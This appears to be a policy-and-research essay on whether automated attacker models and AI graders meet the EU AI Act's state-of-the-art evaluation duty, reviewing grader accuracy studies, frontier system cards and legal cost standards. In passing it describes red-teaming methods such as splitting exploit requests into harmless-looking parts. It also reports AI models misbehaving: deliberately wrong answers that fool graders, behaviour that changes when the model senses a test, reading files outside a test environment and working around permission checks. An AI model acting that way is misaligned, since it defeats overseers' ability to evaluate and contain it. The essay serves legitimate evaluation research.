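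Training an attacker model on a grader's scores creates the same problem, and so does using one grader both to choose attacks and to score them. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) had an attacker model write questions in the voices of invented people, such as engineers and pharmacists, and used Llama Guard 2 to grade the replies of six small target models. Another model was trained to predict how many of the six would reply unsafely to a given question, and the questions predicted to get unsafe replies from all six went into the hardest set. That set succeeded against GPT-4o 82% of the time, again according to Llama Guard 2. Questions whose answers Llama Guard 2 tends to wrongly judge unsafe were therefore more likely to enter the set and to count as successes.

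One example from the hardest set in Diao and colleagues' paper shows why this matters. An engineer who maintains satellite systems asks which security flaws in satellite communication people overlook. GPT-4o names missing encryption and recommends adding it, which does not seem harmful.

*Coin Flip* recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, a single flag has a 22% chance of being a real success, and ten flags have a 92% chance of including at least one. But the 22% is an average over many requests and targets. For a request the target always refuses, all ten flags are false, so a person still has to read them.

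### Graders that agree with each other

A panel of graders would be a good remedy if its members made different mistakes. To test this, the researchers computed an agreement score for each response:

agreement = 1 − H(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of graders that flag the response, and H is the binary entropy, which measures how evenly the vote splits. With four graders, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. For several of the 100 requests, the graders were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

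The researchers also measured each grader's accuracy on responses that the other three had all got wrong. For three of the four graders, accuracy fell from between 51% and 59% overall to between 17% and 30% on those responses. It would have stayed about the same if the graders' errors were independent. A majority vote would repeat these shared mistakes and look more trustworthy than a single verdict.

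Part of this overlap may come from the labels. The labelers counted a partial answer with heavy caveats as harmful, whereas the HarmBench classifier is instructed not to count vague responses. Where the definitions differ, several graders can be marked wrong on the same response even though each applied its own rule correctly. Labeling errors would have the same effect, but if the 95% agreement in the review is typical, they are too rare to explain accuracy in the fifties.

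Test designers could avoid the hard cases. The researchers kept only the 41 requests that the graders judged most accurately and published them as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Average accuracy rose to 70%, but the graders would still be wrong on three in ten of the balanced responses, and the benchmark leaves out the harms that are hardest to recognize.

### Studies that found high agreement

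Researchers often validate a grader on a sample of human labels before using it in a paper. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defense against jailbreaks, tested seven models as graders. Three human experts labeled 50 responses from each type of attack and 400 responses to harmless requests, and the majority label counted as correct. For the harmless requests, the grader had to recognize whether the target had refused.

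*Is it my preference?* (2026), a paper about attacks on AI agents' memory, includes a check of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Two people repeated the model's security reviews of 10 comments and 25 descriptions of tools that agents can use, and a third person settled disagreements.

| Task | Agreement between people | Grader's agreement with the final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues: did the response materially help with a harmful request? | 99.1% | 98.3% (GPT-4o, the best of seven) |
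| Yin and colleagues: did the target refuse a harmless request? | 90.4% | 89.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of seven) |
| *Is it my preference?*: security reviews of 25 tool descriptions | 92% | 88% (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| *Is it my preference?*: security reviews of 10 comments | 90% | 90% (GPT-5.6 Luna) |

A larger study, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), had similar findings. It used eight datasets from public benchmarks, including one of jailbreaks, and concluded that model graders are a viable alternative to people for "basic quality and security assessments". It did not test whether an attack could fool the grader itself.

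The table's two columns are not quite comparable. The grader is compared with a label that three people produced between them, which is more reliable than one person's, so the comparison slightly favors the grader. The samples for GPT-5.6 Luna are also tiny. On the tool descriptions, the model matched the final label in 22 of 25 cases, and the two people matched each other in 23. A result of 22 out of 25 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 70% to 96%.

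### How one grader can score both 55% and 95%

The proportion of easy responses matters more than any of this. Suppose a test produces 10,000 responses. The target refuses in 9,000 of them, and the grader marks them all as harmless. Half of the other 1,000 are harmful, and the grader judges this group with 55% accuracy. It catches 275 of the harmful responses, misses 225 and wrongly flags 225 harmless ones.

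The grader is 55% accurate on the difficult responses but 95.5% accurate on all 10,000. The reported success rate would be 5%, the same as the true rate, even though the grader missed nearly half of the harmful responses and nearly half of its flags were false. A grader that cleared every response would be 95% accurate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.53 for the first grader and 0 for the second, so it separates them better than accuracy does.

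Coin Flip tested mostly difficult cases because it labeled no responses that StrongREJECT had cleared. Most attacks fail, and labeling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But the paper's accuracy figures do not apply to a whole test, which would include those refusals. The paper also cannot estimate how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

The check by Yin and colleagues probably had the opposite problem. By GPT-4o's grading, the attacks succeeded about 24% of the time against the undefended target and 3% against the defended one, averaged over the types of attack. If the 50 responses of each type came from the undefended target, a grader that always answered "safe" would have been right about 76% of the time, and GPT-4o's 98.3% is impressive. If they came from the defended target, the same grader would have scored about 97%, higher than five of the seven models.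 Yin and colleagues do not state which target the responses came from or how many of them were harmful.

Diao and colleagues validated Llama Guard 2 against three experts on 200 entries from their own dataset and 200 from another. Its F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were 0.83 and 0.75, ahead of GPT-4o's 0.77 and 0.66. F1 depends on the share of harmful entries, which the researchers do not report alongside the scores. If 72% of the entries were harmful, a grader that flagged everything would score 0.84. The experts also followed Llama Guard's own guidelines, which gave it an advantage over general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the experts labeled the questions or the answers, and only labels on the answers would validate a grader of answers.

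A high agreement rate on a mixed sample therefore mostly shows that a grader can recognize refusals. A developer also needs the grader's precision and recall on responses where the target at least partly complied. The Coin Flip study is good evidence that the four graders it tested are unreliable on such responses, but they are open models much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. The 35 security reviews by GPT-5.6 Luna are too few to show how much newer graders have improved.

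### Whether a dangerous answer would work

All of these studies measured agreement about whether a response complied or helped. A provider testing for chemical, biological or hacking risks also needs to know whether the answer would work. The Coin Flip labelers had instructions to ignore this, so malicious code counted as harmful if the target had tried to comply, even if the code would never run. Yin and colleagues gave their experts a stricter manual, which requires actionable help but doesn't tell them to check the technical content.

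A grader's agreement with laypeople's labels can be perfect and still misleading. Suppose a target answers 100 questions about a dangerous chemical, and a chemist would find that 20 of the answers could work. A layperson and a grader might both flag all 100 because each one contains quantities, temperatures and numbered steps. They agree completely, but the grader's precision by the chemist's standard is only 20%. A provider that relied on the grader also couldn't tell which 20 answers to worry about.

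There is evidence that graders make this mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025) as finding that graders respond more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge, and that many supposed jailbreaks had produced invented or useless instructions. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found that some target models fool graders with answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong. These errors inflate the attack success rate.

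Tone can also skew graders' judgments. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that an apology at the start of a response shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. A grader might therefore miss one correct and crucial detail in a polite answer, which would be the more serious mistake if the answer concerned a biological weapon.

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits what validating a grader against their labels can show. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They are both right or both wrong, and so agree, 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A grader that was always right would agree with either expert only 90% of the time. A grader that reaches 82% agreement with an expert is therefore doing as well as another expert, and one that reaches 90% may be perfect, though either figure alone might look mediocre. Using the majority label of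 several experts raises the agreement a perfect grader can reach, but it costs more.

### Safety research as a test of expert judgment

Alignment research provides one measurement of how far experts agree when there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The task does not involve harmful content, but it resembles expert grading because only a knowledgeable person can judge the answer, and a weak proposal can be as fluent as a strong one.

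Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with members of the other pair about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

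Discussion alone did not help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only for revised judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. That estimate often combines scores from different people, because many pairs had no second researcher who had read both proposals. On the 50 pairs that had one, agreement was 83%. Both figures are ceilings for clear cases only, because the filters removed the pairs that researchers found hard.

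Even on these clear cases, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal only 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to 41%. With only 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so nearly all of the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests does not guarantee this kind of judgment.

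Some of the errors have causes that could also affect safety graders. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy on the 18 pairs that answered the same question rose by 17 points. A safety grader might likewise reward an answer for addressing a harmful request point by point, whether or not the answer is correct.

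The human scores are imperfect too. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Hurried scoring would lower agreement between people and make their preferences harder for a model to predict. A panel of virologists with half a day for each answer might agree more often, both with each other and with a model.

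### Models that judge their own work

Providers often use a grader from the same model family as the target because they build both. Model graders tend to favor their own output, but the effect of this preference on a safety test is hard to predict. A grader that overrates a related model's answer might score it as more useful to a criminal and flag it, or as more responsible and clear it.

A model's judgments of its own plans are not especially well informed either. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six frontier models proposed experiments based on seven papers, ranked the experiments and forecast which would succeed. Their forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had only the paper and the written plans. The experiments the models ranked highest were also not clearly better than the ones they had written first. The evidence is weaker because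 other models judged the results.

A grader from a different company than the tested model may still share its preferences. *TIGER* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models learned to predict which research ideas each of five raters, three AI models and two PhD researchers, would prefer. Predictors trained on one AI model's preferences correctly predicted another AI model's 76% to 91% of the time, but the PhD researchers' only 46% to 67% of the time. A predictor trained on one PhD researcher's preferences correctly predicted the other's 75% of the time. Two people are too few to represent researchers in general, but the pattern matches the Coin Flip finding that graders share mistakes.

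A provider that compares two graders should have people read some of the responses on which the graders agree, as well as those on which they differ. Checking only the disagreements would save much expert time but miss every error that both graders make.

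## Whether the automated methods meet a state-of-the-art duty

The argument that automated attacks and automated scoring satisfy Article 55 has four premises:

1. Article 55 requires the most effective evaluation method available.
2. For the risk under test, automated attacks and scoring are more effective than the other methods in use.
3. Their results are valid, meaning accurate enough to support a decision about the risk.
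4. The provider can't obtain or build anything better, including automated tests that human experts check.

If all four are true, a provider may rely on the two methods alone. The last three depend on the risk, so the argument could hold for prompt injection but not for biological weapons, even for the same model.

### The level Article 55 requires

The first premise uses the middle level of the German scale, and a provider could object that Article 55 requires less. The article only requires tools to "reflect" the state of the art, and it also requires protocols to be "standardised". A standardised protocol usually records what many people in a field already do, so on this reading a provider would comply by testing its models the way its competitors do.

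The wording gives this interpretation little support. On this reading, "standardised" and "state of the art" would mean nearly the same thing, and legislators would have had no reason to write both. A standards body can also specify an excellent method as easily as a mediocre one. The objection matters little in practice for companies that signed the European Commission's Code of Practice, because Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" with methods that suit the model and the risk.

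The Code does not quantify the state-of-the-art duty. Its chairs left performance indicators out of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told readers not to expect any in the final version. A provider therefore can't point to a permitted grader error or a minimum number of attacks. Following the Code's outline isn't enough either. The European Commission (2025) describes the Safety and Security chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices", but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on that chapter and writes that it does not believe the result is state of the art.

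Recital (a) of the Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Suppose a provider removes a model's refusals, gives it search tools and many attempts, and finds with a simple automated quiz that it still can't answer basic questions about laboratory equipment. The quiz would be enough to rule out the model giving expert help with a virus, because a model that fails the easy steps will also fail the hard ones.

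The models under Article 55 are rarely that weak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports a score of 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. A result like that doesn't rule out the risk, so better tests are needed. A provider also can't use the exception because an attacker failed to get past the safeguards. A run without successes only puts an upper bound on the success rate of the attacks used in that run.

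The scope of the exception is also unclear because it appears only in a recital, while the Code's rules for testing a model's capabilities and safeguards repeat "at least state-of-the-art" without any exception.

### Lighter tests during development

Measure 1.2 of the Code gives automated evaluations as its example of "lighter-touch model evaluations that need not adhere to Appendix 3". Signatories must run these lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. Appendix 3 contains the quality requirements for a full risk assessment, which a provider must complete at least before it places the model on the market.

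Automated tests can also be thorough, so citing them as an example of lighter testing does not necessarily mean that they are second-rate. Appendix 3 sets out how good the evaluations must be and mostly leaves open who or what carries them out. Measure 3.2 lists benchmarks, question sets and simulations among the possible methods, and software usually runs all of these. An automated evaluation can therefore form part of a full assessment if it meets the requirements of Appendix 3.

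Providers could make the opposite mistake of treating the clause as a general exemption. If the Code applied to the bookshop chatbot, its developer could run the 200 spoiler attempts after every week of training without proving that the grader was accurate, but would have to prove it to rely on the same attempts in the launch assessment. The exemption also exists only in the Code, as Article 55 does not distinguish light evaluations from full ones. However, the Commission has found the Code adequate and would probably not fault a signatory for following it.

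Lighter tests still matter because their results help determine whether the provider has to look more closely. A grader used for screening needs high recall more than high precision, because a missed failure can delay a necessary assessment, while a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation.

Automated scores can affect whether a provider must have a model tested externally. Under Appendix 2.2, a provider does not need external evaluators for a given risk if it can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)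 for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, so Anthropic could hardly have used this exemption for cyberattacks with Mythos 5.1 as the reference.

### How developers divide the work

The Mythos 5.1 card shows how one leading provider combines automated tests with human judgment. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and hired or invited outside testers for others. The last row of the table draws on *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method that describes about 2,300 sessions per model.

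| What Anthropic tests | Automated part | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Virology and DNA-design tests with automatic scores | Experts attack the model and rate how much it helps |
| Ability to exploit software flaws | Software checks whether the model obtained a secret; an AI grader checks whether it used the intended flaw | Experts audited runs to validate the grader |
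| Safeguards against hacking requests | An attacker model makes up to 400 calls per session; software checks whether it reached its goal | Outside red-teamers attack the same safeguards |
| Misconduct by the model | An AI auditor runs the sessions and a separate grader scores them | People wrote the roughly 1,150 scenarios |

The balance between automated and human evidence differs by risk. Anthropic cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace rare weapons expertise, and human reviewers reported much of this. For misconduct, the automated results carry more weight. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on its automated behavioral audit, and when it announced Claude Mythos 5, it likewise based its statement about misaligned behavior on an automated assessment.

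OpenAI also uses both GPT-Red and human red-teamers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before release, and that most of the results come from offline tests. Google's practice is harder to judge from outside. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro gave only a brief overview of its tests and often left out the results. The Code requires only a summary for the public, and the AI Office receives the full report, so these omissions don't show that Google tested less.

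Common use is evidence that automated testing is accepted practice, but it is weaker evidence that automated testing is enough, because none of these companies relies on it alone for weapons or hacking risks.

### Whether automated tests are the most effective

The second premise is most plausible where an attack has a definite goal and software can confirm success. GPT-Red's results on prompt injection are the best evidence for it. In Anthropic's tests of its hacking safeguards, the attacker model receives feedback when a filter blocks a request and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Each task has a checkable outcome, such as encrypting a directory and contacting a control server. Anthropic ran the complete test eight times for each of four models. A person could do the same work, but probably not that many times.

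Human red-teamers at the company Trajectory Labs found an approach that such a test could miss. They spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests, and never got a working exploit from it alone. In ten sessions, however, they split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of these sessions they obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic's policy permitted the individual requests, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided.

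The security company Gray Swan ran its own trained attacker against the same model. In 24 scenarios with known flaws, the attacker produced no working exploit. It also tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that have both good and bad uses, and got useful answers to two of the latter. The tasks differed from those of Trajectory Labs, so the results can't be used to rank the two. If the attacker tried each harmful question once and the questions were a random sample, zero successes out of 100 would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 3%.

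An attacker model can also split tasks if its developer lets it open fresh conversations and call a second model, which is probably easy to arrange. But the developer has to think of this first, and in this case people had already done so.

Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviors. An attacker with a fixed goal contributes little to this. An automated audit contributes more because the auditor invents much of the scenario and the grader scores about 30 kinds of behavior, including some the scenario's writer may not have had in mind. Still, the report that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it came from an outside partner rather than from the audit.

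Anthropic's monitoring of real internal use found other unexpected behavior, such as the model working around broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If an audit session were no more likely to bring out such behavior than an ordinary completion, 2,300 sessions would have at most a 21% chance of containing a single case. Audits try to provoke misconduct, so the real chance may be much higher, but nobody knows by how much. This is partly an argument for using a different automated method, since automated monitoring can cover far more ordinary use than human reviewers can.

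Under Appendix 3.2, testers should be as capable as the people who might misuse the model. The appendix requires techniques that reduce the risk that testers miss a capability or the model hides one, such as extra computing time, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. Several of these take little effort when automated. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight developers report, lists flexible token limits and repeated attempts among the methods in use. Anthropic gave its red-teamers a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training, but it still refused or underperformed on a small share of the dangerous biology tasks.

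Even an automated test may make too few attempts. The attacker in Anthropic's own test has 400 calls, while the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak needed about 660,000. Account bans would prevent most criminals from making that many calls, but perhaps not a group with many accounts. The Code doesn't set a single level of attacker skill for misuse, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a provider's misuse scenario involves a group like that, the provider has to explain why 400 calls are a fair substitute for the attempts the group could make.

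Appendix 3.3 requires a provider to examine its safeguards in more depth the more its claim of safety depends on them. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, so its case for a general release depends heavily on the filters around Fable 5.1. The provider must consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got past them and how likely they are to become less effective. Repeating an automated test is a good way to check whether they work as planned. For the other two questions, the provider must follow what attackers outside the company are doing, which it can't learn from an attacker model that never receives this information.

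### Whether the measurements are valid

An objection to the third premise is that graders make mistakes, sometimes enough to reverse a release decision. But Appendix 3.1 requires valid evaluations, not a perfect grader. A provider can label a sample from the same test, use the labels to correct the reported rate, and publish an uncertainty interval. The Code's examples of ways to show internal validity include large samples, repeated runs, close inspection of transcripts and reports of how often human labelers agree. A provider that does these things has a good case that its evaluations are valid, at least where the labelers can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.

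Software checks avoid much of the problem, but not always all of it. In ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 real vulnerabilities, the model gets an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an attack that reads a secret. A model sometimes gets the secret through a different flaw, so an AI grader checks which one it used. In Anthropic's tests, that grader is always the model under test. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor therefore uses a different grader for each, and a model that grades more leniently would look more capable. The effect is probably small, because a model first has to obtain the secret, but using the same grader for all models would remove it.

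Anthropic doubts some of its automated scoring in biology. One test asks a model to design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic writes that the scoring may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not produce a functional virus. Such errors would weaken the test's internal validity, and Anthropic plans to retire it.

It is harder to show that results hold outside the test. In Anthropic's test of how well a model can run a covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a serious manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated rather than real people. On the virology test with images, Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average, but the biology experts who worked with the model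 gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Both results can be right, because answering questions about viruses is only part of building a weapon.

Awareness of being tested affects behavioral audits most. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the successors to the 5.1 models in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that, according to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. To produce these figures, an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10, with scores of 6 or more counting toward the total.

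cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The objection is a good one, because the 43% figure can't be turned into a correction. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2% of all sessions. If awareness had suppressed all misconduct in 43% of them, the rate in the remaining 57% would be about 3.5%, and this might be closer to the rate in real use. If awareness had instead led the model to play along with artificial scenarios, the rate in real use could be below 2%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes among its limitations. To meet the external validity requirement, a provider would need to show how much the awareness matters, for instance by running the same scenarios with and without it.

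Automation's clearest advantage over people is reproducibility, because a provider can give the AI Office the code and data to repeat a test. But small changes to a test can still affect its results. After Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably treats these differences as too small to be meaningful, so the test can't reliably rank models this close together. When Anthropic changed the tasks and upgraded a grader in its safeguard test, it reran the test on all four models it wanted to compare.

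Measure 7.3 gives the AI Office some means of checking this. Before release, a provider must report how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it drew out the model's capabilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with human ones. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Outside reviewers get much less information. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses transparency and verifiability from the published cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

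Five samples are too few to audit a grader. If a grader misjudges 5% of responses, five random samples have only a 23% chance of including a mistake. If it flags 15% of responses as harmful, the samples have a 44% chance of including none of those. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake at the 5% error rate, and more to estimate that rate. The Code allows the Office to request a "sufficiently large" number. For expert-level questions, the Office would also need someone able to recognize the mistakes.

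### Whether something better is within reach

Even an effective and valid automated test does not meet the state-of-the-art duty if the provider could improve it by adding people. Anthropic's practice shows that this improvement is possible for weapons risks. Anthropic convened specialists in chemical and biological defense, virology and biosecurity, and paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI models. Another large provider would find it hard to argue that such experts are unavailable. On Schmitz's reading, they would count as available even if they were expensive, although proportionality may limit how many a provider must use.

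The reviewers also found problems that an automatic score could miss. They documented order-of-magnitude scaling errors and dose and yield figures that turned out to be guesses. Plant disease specialists noticed that several resistance genes in a plan would interfere with one another, which the model had not mentioned. People who knew how to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A grader with the same knowledge gaps as the target would probably miss them too.

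Supporters of automation can answer that expert judgment is also unreliable. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as equal to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero. In the exercise with the five biologists, graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Adding a small panel does not necessarily make a test more accurate, and a provider that relied on three ratings would also have problems with internal validity.

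Recital (f) of the Code gives this answer some legal weight, because it says that a provider that can demonstrate equal or better safety results by more efficient means should receive recognition for advancing the state of the art. An automated grader could qualify, since efficiency is its main attraction. But the provider must first demonstrate that safety is equal or better, and the studies directly comparing human and automated attackers did not test domain experts. The disagreement among experts is a reason to use more of them, or better questions, until someone shows that a model performs as well as they do.

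Two of the Code's requirements prevent signatories from removing people from evaluations entirely. Appendix 3.4 requires the teams responsible for evaluations to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. As evidence, the Code suggests a doctorate, recognized publications or three years of relevant work, which are qualifications only people hold. It does not require the expert to write every attack or read every answer. A virologist could satisfy this requirement by designing the test, labeling a sample and investigating odd results, while a model does most of the work.

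Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators, unless the model counts as similarly safe or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified. These evaluators may use automated tests, but they need adequate time and access. As an example, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, which covers design and analysis as well as access. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It based its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and added a few tests of its own. Ten days of access is not necessarily too little, but a provider would still have to explain the difference.

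The Code also requires that evaluators reach their conclusions free from the provider's control. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) reports the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2. METR's right to approve the text makes this arrangement easier to defend, but publishing the original draft too would remove the doubt about METR's independence.

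### Technical standards

A published standard for attacker models and graders would make these judgments easier. Under Recital (d) of the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards, such as those of ISO and IEC, but only "to the extent they cover the provisions" of the chapter. A standard for ordinary benchmarks would therefore help with scoring and reproducibility but would not establish whether an attacker model is strong enough.

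The international guidance on validating graders and NIST's case for human competitions both include a role for people in testing. Neither has the legal effect of a harmonised standard, so a provider has to show the quality of its own tests.

### Four uses on the two scales

The case for automation is strongest for screening during development. The main providers use it, the Code gives it as an example, and no group of people could repeat thousands of attempts at every stage of training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, so the practices of three or four companies do much to establish best practice in the Code's sense. The German scale also takes into account the wider profession and the record in practice, where the method is newer.

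Tests of safeguards can reach the state of the art when the attacker adapts to the target and software confirms the result. Under the German scale, it also matters whether others can obtain the method. GPT-Red is an internal tool, but Gray Swan uses its own attacker to test other companies' models, and any provider can prompt a general-purpose model to do similar work. Under the Code, an automated attacker is at the forefront only if it is among the strongest. Trajectory Labs' results are a reason to keep using human red-teamers as well.

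Behavioral audits are harder to classify. Anyone can run Petri, Anthropic's free audit tool, and no other method covers as many situations. That is enough to meet the German middle level if effectiveness means breadth. The Code also requires external validity, which a provider can't establish while its model's awareness of the test changes the results by an unknown amount.

Grading expert-level harm without experts does not reach the state of the art on either scale. A model grader can sort responses and discard obvious refusals, which saves experts a lot of time. But experts are still better at judging whether a dangerous answer would work, and a provider can consult them.

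| Use of automated methods | German maturity scale | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Screening during development | State of the art, moving toward the generally accepted rules | Best practice, which is enough for the lighter tests in Measure 1.2 |
| Testing safeguards | State of the art if the attacker adapts and software confirms success | State of the art with a leading attacker and human red-teamers; probably below it with the attacker alone |
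| Auditing behavior | State of the art for breadth, with a short record | At the forefront as a technique, but external validity is unproven |
| Grading expert-level harm | Below the state of the art without expert review | Below the state of the art without expert review; useful as a first filter |

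## How cost enters the legal standard

Virologists cost more than a model, so a provider that wants to grade dangerous answers without them needs a cost-sensitive standard, meaning a legal standard that takes a measure's cost into account. Many laws include cost in the definition of the required technique, list it as a separate factor beside the state of the art, or consider it in a general test of reasonable care. They differ in who can use cost as a justification and in how much less protection the cheaper method may provide.

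### Cost in the definition of the technique

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), on industrial emissions, bases the limits in a factory's permit on the "best available techniques". Under Article 3(10), a technique is available only if the relevant industry can use it "under economically and technically viable conditions, taking into consideration the costs and advantages". The technique must also be reasonably accessible to the operator. A filter that removes nearly all of a pollutant but would bankrupt most plants in the sector is not "available", so regulators do not base the standard limits on it.

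The definition mainly concerns costs across the sector. Under Article 15(5), a single plant can get looser limits if meeting the standard ones would bring "disproportionately higher costs compared to the environmental benefits", but only because of its location, local environment or technical characteristics, not because it is short of money. The authority has to record its reasons, make sure the plant causes no significant pollution, and reassess the exception at least every four years.

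Under a definition like this, a provider could omit expert review of dangerous answers only if it were not viable for frontier model developers in general. Anthropic already uses expert reviewers, so an argument that such review is not viable would probably fail.

### Cost beside the state of the art

Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR list cost separately from the state of the art. Companies that handle personal data must take both into account, along with the nature of the processing and the risks to people. Article 21 of NIS2, the EU's current cybersecurity directive, similarly refers to the state of the art and relevant standards "as well as the cost of implementation" (reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*). The measures must still provide a level of security appropriate to the risk.

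The state of the art remains objective under these laws, but Schmitz accepts that high costs can justify departing from it. A company can therefore concede that a better technique exists but argue that its cost is out of proportion to the risk.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, takes a stricter view of the GDPR. According to the law firm VBB's summary, *EDPB Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, the Board's position is that a company should plan for and spend whatever it costs to implement all the data protection principles effectively. On this reading, a company can use cost to choose between effective measures but not to justify an ineffective one. Schmitz's view is compatible with this if the cheaper technique is less advanced but still gives adequate protection.

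### Cost in a test of reasonable care

US negligence law often has no specific technique to measure a company against, so courts ask whether the company took reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the court had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless after the barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on "whether B is less than L multiplied by P", where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the loss and P is the probability of that loss without the precaution. American courts use the formula more as a guide than as a calculation.

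British safety law gives cost less weight. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual interpretation of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), under which an employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

For example, a guard rail that removes a 1% chance of a €2 million injury prevents €20,000 of expected harm. Both tests require the rail if it costs €10,000. If it costs €30,000, Hand's test does not require it, but an employer in Britain would probably still have to install it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. British law sets no fixed ratio, but for nuclear sites Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used factors of about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for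 high ones.

| Rule | Operative words | What a company can argue |
|---|---|---|
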